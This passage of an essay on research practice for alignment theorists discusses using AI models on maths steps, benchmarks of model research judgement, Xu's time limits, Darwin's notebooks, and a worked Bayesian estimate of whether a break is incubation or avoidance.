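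She can't choose a row with any confidence without knowing what sorts of problem defeat the model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems defeated it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks the company should release that data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

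The answer also depends on which model she asks and how. Mowshowitz quotes someone whose own AI agents had already solved some of the 372 problems before the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* describes a Stanford mathematician who had the same open problem put to each new OpenAI reasoning model for about a year. The answers were wrong until 2025, when a model responded that it couldn't solve the problem. This was an improvement because he no longer had to find the mistake in a false proof, but it was no better as evidence about the problem than the earlier wrong answers.

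She also has to check a success. About 42% of OpenAI's main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix problems that included faulty proofs and hypotheses.

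It makes sense to read the hypotheses first, because a model could "solve" the two-camera problem by assuming that every hack leaves a trace in the AI's records. The proof might be correct and pass in Lean, but it would solve an easier problem. She may also be unable to learn anything from a correct proof. Infobae mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. That may not matter if she only needed the lemma to continue, but if she hoped the proof would show her how to think about the theorem, she is still stuck.

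Models also provide a new kind of displacement activity. A theorist can reword the prompt, start three more attempts and read a forty-page proof that breaks down on page 31, all while staying on the right subject. By Steel's formula this should be very tempting, because a reply is nearly certain and arrives soon. The Stanford mathematician's habit was much safer, since it took him one email per model. She could similarly limit herself by posing the step once, after writing down what she will do if the attempt succeeds or fails. If she has sent twenty prompts since Monday and written nothing of her own, she is probably using the model to avoid the problem.

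### Asking a model to judge the direction

She should give very little weight to the model's answer to a broader question, such as whether the whole approach is worth another month. The finished *TASTE* benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals between which researchers had a clear and confident preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model they tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points, so that model may do hardly better than chance, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

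Suppose a theorist is 70% sure that she should work on direction A rather than B, and an AI model recommends B. If the model is right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers, her confidence in A should fall only to 61%. The same advice from someone who is right 77% of the time would bring it down to 41%, which is enough to change her mind.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with each other and the models had not. In the thread about *TASTE*, its co-creator accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Fable 5 also scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. The benchmark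 measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project will work. But a theorist who asks a model for a verdict is giving it much the same task as the benchmark did, and nothing in the results suggests she should defer to it.

Models seem to have a similar weakness when they suggest directions themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models a 2025 snapshot of the research literature and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models rated them furthest behind the human papers on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to the proposals with no human counterpart, so originality alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The models came closest to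 the human papers on presentation, so a direction suggested by a model will probably look better than it is.

A theorist would do better to ask a model about a particular step and decide for herself, or with colleagues, whether the step is worth taking. If she does want a model to compare two directions, she should ask twice and reverse the order the second time. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 questions, notes that swapping the order of two options changes many models' answers, so it counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. She should also avoid leading questions such as "Would it be reasonable to let this rest for another month?", which encourage the model to say yes.

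A safer way to use a model is for the researcher to give it her notes from before and after the break and ask which claims, cases or questions appear only in the later ones. A colleague who asks what is new makes the same comparison, but has to rely on memory of the last conversation. The model may list a rewording as a new idea, but she can check each item against the notes.

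## How long to go on with nothing to show

Alignment theorists disagree about how long a researcher should carry on without a result. Mark Xu would start to worry within days. Some of his readers think a rule like that would have stopped some of the best theoretical work ever done, and their main example is Darwin.

### Xu's time limits

Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, based mostly on his conversations with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, divides algorithm design into four modes: working out what you want to happen in realistic cases, translating that into cases simple enough to do by hand, proposing an algorithm that handles them, and looking for a case where the algorithm fails. Xu thinks it is common to spend a day or two in one mode, but he would start to worry after about three.

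Xu's three-day limit applies to time spent in one mode, not time without a result, because he worries about losing the feedback that comes from moving between modes. A theorist who spends three days inventing algorithms for the two cameras and never tries to break one has reached the limit, even if she has six algorithms. If she instead proposes one on Monday, breaks it on Tuesday and revises what she wants on Wednesday, she has not reached the limit, although nothing she made has survived. When she reaches it, she can change modes without leaving her desk.

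He allows longer for results. Over days and weeks, he expects a theorist to have units of progress, and he warns her not to settle for a feeling that she understands more. Failures can count as progress. The early proposals for ELK all failed, but he says they gave the researchers a much better sense of where the difficulty lay. He also leaves some room for slow thinking. If a theorist can't see how her answers to two cases fit together, he suggests, among other things, stewing on examples until her intuition sharpens.

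Xu says he is describing one way to do one type of research. Another reader asked whether "days or weeks" would also suit computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory a problem needs. The answer probably depends on how long it takes to test an idea. A theorist who can check a rule for two cameras in an afternoon has time for several attempts in three days. If she had to spend a month learning a new technique for each attempt, three days would be too short to judge her progress. A limit of a few attempts would transfer between fields better than a limit in days, though nobody has tested either.

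### The objection from Darwin and Einstein

The reader who brought up Darwin's year and a half of confusion says it ended when the answer came to Darwin in a carriage, shortly after he read the economist Thomas Malthus.

The same reader objects that Xu's advice against unguided exploration would have kept Darwin off the Beagle, where he spent five years as a naturalist largely for fun. But this objection is about how to find a problem. Darwin wasn't stuck on the origin of species when he boarded the ship, so we can learn little from the voyage about how long to stay with a problem once you are stuck.

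Other people interested in alignment make a similar argument, citing Einstein, who took about ten years to develop one of his ideas and described wandering about for weeks in a state of "psychic tension". They argue that the hardest parts of alignment need people who are willing to stay confused for years with nothing to publish. One sceptic found this appealing but had seen little promising work from people who aspired to it, unless they were also visibly very clever. Another participant worried that it is hard to choose whom to fund if good work shows no visible results for years.

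Somebody else pointed out that neither man was silent. Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500. Einstein also had help with general relativity from a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann. The letter counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover whole lives and include personal letters. Darwin's total comes to about three a week over fifty years, and he could have written most of them after he was famous. The relevant evidence is what he wrote while he was confused, and much of that survives.

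### What Darwin had on paper

According to his *Journal*, Darwin opened his first notebook on the "transmutation of species" in July 1837. He had been thinking about South American fossils and the species of the Galapagos since about March. His entry on Malthus in *Notebook D* is dated 28 September 1838, so the reader's estimate of a year and a half is about right, counting from March.

In his carriage, long after he moved to Down in 1842, Darwin worked out why the descendants of one species grow more and more different from each other. He already had the idea of natural selection, which he says in *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography* struck him at once when he read Malthus for amusement. He was astonished that he had overlooked the problem of explaining this divergence, so he can't have spent the intervening years stuck on it.

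The year of confusion that the reader places between artificial and natural selection is also doubtful. It comes from Darwin's autobiography, written in about 1876, nearly forty years after the events. He recalls seeing early on that breeders succeed by selection, but not seeing for some time how selection could work in nature. White, Hodge and Radick (2021), in *Darwin's Analogical Theorising before the Origin*, argue that he reached natural selection first and only afterwards thought of comparing it with breeding, to support the theory. In *Darwin's Argument by Analogy*, they date the earliest surviving text of the comparison to about the first week of December, some ten weeks after the Malthus entry.

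The evidence from White and colleagues isn't conclusive, because Darwin cut pages out of his notebooks and some have never been found. De Beer (1960), in *Darwin's notebooks on transmutation of species*, thought he saw the parallel with breeding in Notebook D. Darwin may well have known that breeders select without yet treating their practice as a model for nature. But if White and colleagues are right, he never spent a year stuck between the two insights.

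Missing pages have misled historians before. De Beer thought that Darwin read Malthus in October 1838, after finishing Notebook D, and so concluded that Darwin had found natural selection independently of Malthus. But Darwin's entry on Malthus, dated 28 September, was on pages he had removed from the notebook, and de Beer and two colleagues published it only in 1967.

On any of these accounts, Darwin wrote a great deal while he was looking for the answer. The dates in Evans (1984), *Darwin's use of the analogy between artificial and natural selection*, show that he had filled two notebooks by July 1838 and then filled the 180 pages of Notebook D in under three months. These were pocket notebooks, but he wrote about eighty pages between 1 and 25 September, with entries on at least eleven dates.

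Much of this was reasoning. In an argument that de Beer reconstructs from the first notebook, each step is a guess with a consequence that Darwin could check. Offspring vary, yet species stay constant, perhaps because interbreeding across the whole population cancels the variation. If so, a group cut off from the rest should drift away from the original type, and animals on isolated islands do differ from their relatives on the mainland. But if species keep splitting, some must also die out, or their number would grow without limit. Fossils show that some have died out.

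Darwin was also testing a theory during this period, though a mistaken one, so "confused" describes him poorly. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin's species notebooks* explains that he first thought species changed through a process of development akin to sexual reproduction, and that he gave this up after reading Malthus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Darwin* similarly describes him working out common descent, then looking for a cause of change within life itself, before turning to pressure from outside.

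One small episode from early September looks very much like Xu's loop. The naturalist William Yarrell had told Darwin that when two breeds are crossed, the older one has more influence on the offspring. Darwin then saw a cross between a goose and a Penguin duck, an odd-shaped bird that looked to him like a product of artificial breeding. The offspring took after the duck, a counterexample he noted as a "strange anomaly" in Yarrell's law. He tried to explain it away, but three pages later he asked whether the law was mistaken and a breed's influence depended on its having arisen locally, not on its age, which gave him a new rule to test.

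### No result and no trace

A result answers all or part of the question, while a trace is a dated record of attempts that someone could compare with what came before. Darwin went more than a year without a result on why living things are so well adapted, but he left a trace almost every week. He would probably have passed Xu's test too, since hypotheses and counterexamples count as units of progress. The reader's objection is therefore weaker than it seems, because Darwin lacked only an answer, and Xu doesn't ask for one every week.

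Still, the objection shows that it can be hard to tell which units lead anywhere. Darwin wrote many pages on heredity, a subject on which de Beer says Darwin's sources misled him as often as not. A supervisor who counted Darwin's counterexamples in September 1838 would have been satisfied with his progress, but might have been just as satisfied if Darwin had never read Malthus.

Darwin judged the period in two opposite ways. On 14 September, two weeks before the Malthus entry, he wrote in his *Journal* that he had "frittered" the previous days away on transmutation theories and on correcting a geological paper. In a letter that the Darwin Correspondence Project dates to the same day, he told the geologist Charles Lyell about a "delightful number of new views" on species, which he said had tempted him to be idle as far as pure geology was concerned. So the species notebooks were partly a way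 of avoiding geology. Lyell might have diagnosed procrastination if he had asked only about the geology, even though Darwin had plenty of new ideas about species to report.

A trace therefore has to concern the problem in question. Darwin, for example, spent eight years on barnacles, about two of which he lost to illness, and produced four volumes. In his autobiography, he says the work helped him with classification in *On the Origin of Species*, but doubts that it was worth so much time. A theorist with forty pages of notes on causal models has a trace too, but it would be sensible to check how many of those pages are about her cameras.

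The trace can be private. The reader who defends Darwin also worries that people drop strange ideas when others laugh at them, and cites the physicist Peter Higgs, who said that today nobody would think him productive enough for an academic job. Darwin kept his notebooks to himself because their subject was controversial. A theorist could write something every week without having to defend it each time. If she later needs funding, dated notes would give a funder something besides publications to judge.

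Neither side has good evidence about how long is too long. Famous successes are a biased sample. Suppose a hundred theorists each spend a year without a result, and five then succeed. Biographers will write about the five, and their readers won't be able to tell whether the success rate was 5% or 50%. Xu's evidence is no better, since his group steadily produced examples and counterexamples but hadn't solved ELK when he wrote. A theorist could make a unit of progress every week for years and never solve the problem.

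Both sides also mean time spent working. A month of working days with nothing written down is a bad sign under either view. During a break, though, a theorist who is letting a bad approach fade has no reason to write anything down. Poincaré wrote nothing about his functions during the excursion. Someone who has been away for weeks will find it more useful to combine whatever signals she has when she considers going back.

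### A worked case

Suppose a theorist has been away from the two-camera problem for three weeks. Every number in this case is invented. Before looking at any signals, she thinks that fruitful incubation and avoidance are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then she notices four things:

- A specific idea has come back to her, that anyone who hacks a camera will want to hide it.
- The written question in her notes is the same as it was three weeks ago.
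- She dreads reopening the notes.
- A colleague asked how the problem stood and heard nothing new.

For each signal, the researcher estimates how often she would see it during fruitful incubation and how often during avoidance. She divides the first figure by the second to get a likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours incubation, and one below 1 favours avoidance. She then multiplies the odds of incubation by each ratio in turn.

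| Signal | Chance if incubating | Chance if avoiding | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability of incubation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| An idea has come back | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The question is unchanged | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| She dreads the notes | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| A colleague hears nothing new | 32% | 80% | 0.4 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

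The product is 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%. If the numbers are right, she is probably avoiding the problem.

Multiplying the ratios probably overstates the case for avoidance. It is correct only if each signal adds something new once she knows whether she is incubating or avoiding. Here, the colleague heard nothing new largely because the question hadn't changed, so she has counted much the same fact twice. If the conversation adds nothing, she should leave it out, and the probability of incubation rises to 33%.

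The dread may also overlap with the other signals. Perhaps she dreads her notes and so hasn't opened them, which is why the question is unchanged and the colleague heard nothing new. If these three signals are really one, she should count only the strongest, the 0.4. The odds are then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 44%, which changes her conclusion from "probably avoiding" to "can't tell" even though her observations are the same.

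Now suppose the written question had changed. She estimates that this happens in 60% of fruitful breaks and 20% of avoidant ones, a ratio of 3. Leaving out the colleague, the odds become 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to 1, or 75%, compared with 33% when the question was unchanged. Also counting a colleague who heard about the change, at 68% against 20%, would raise this to 91%, but that would be double counting again, this time in her favour.

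The result also depends on her starting odds. If her past breaks of this length had mostly been avoidance, she might start at 1 to 3, and the four signals would then lower the chance that she is incubating to 6%. Nobody has measured any of these ratios. Someone who dreads her notes after every break, good or bad, should give dread a ratio of 1, which would raise the 17% to 29%. The calculation also assumes that she is either incubating or avoiding, but she could be exhausted, or could have incubated for a week and then avoided the problem for two.

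The 17% is too rough to treat as a measurement, but calculating it is useful because it makes her ask how often she would see each signal if she were avoiding the problem. The idea about hidden hacks feels like excellent evidence of incubation until she admits that an idea would probably turn up in about a third of her avoidant breaks too.

### Whether to go back for an hour

She doesn't need an accurate probability to decide whether to try a timed return to the problem, because one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other.

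Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if she is avoiding the problem, an hour with her notes has a one-in-four chance of getting her working again, which would save 40 hours she would otherwise lose. The average saving is 10 hours, or 9 after subtracting the hour itself. If she is incubating, she loses the hour and runs a one-in-ten risk of reviving the old approach, which might take another 5 hours, so her average loss is 1.5 hours.

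| Probability of incubation | Average gain from the hour |
|---|---|
| 17% | 7.3 hours |
| 44% | 4.3 hours |
| 75% | 1.1 hours |
| 91% | −0.6 hours |

With these figures, the hour is worth trying unless she is more than about 86% sure that she is incubating. The doubt about overlapping signals moved her from 17% to 44%, which doesn't change what she should do. Even if she were certain that she was incubating, she would lose only an hour and a half on average.

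The answer stays the same even if the hour is much less likely to help. With only a one-in-ten chance of getting her working again, the hour would still gain her 3 hours on average if she was avoiding the problem, and it would be worth trying up to a 67% probability that she was incubating. The main exceptions are a theorist who is ill or exhausted, and one who is only a day or two into a planned break, when the old approach is still easy to revive.

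The hour has another benefit that the calculation leaves out. If the break did produce something, she has to check it consciously at some point, and she can use part of the hour to do that. She could start by adding to the model the idea that hackers hide what they do, then see whether she can still swap the diamond and the hack. She may find within ten minutes that she can, because people hide diamonds too.
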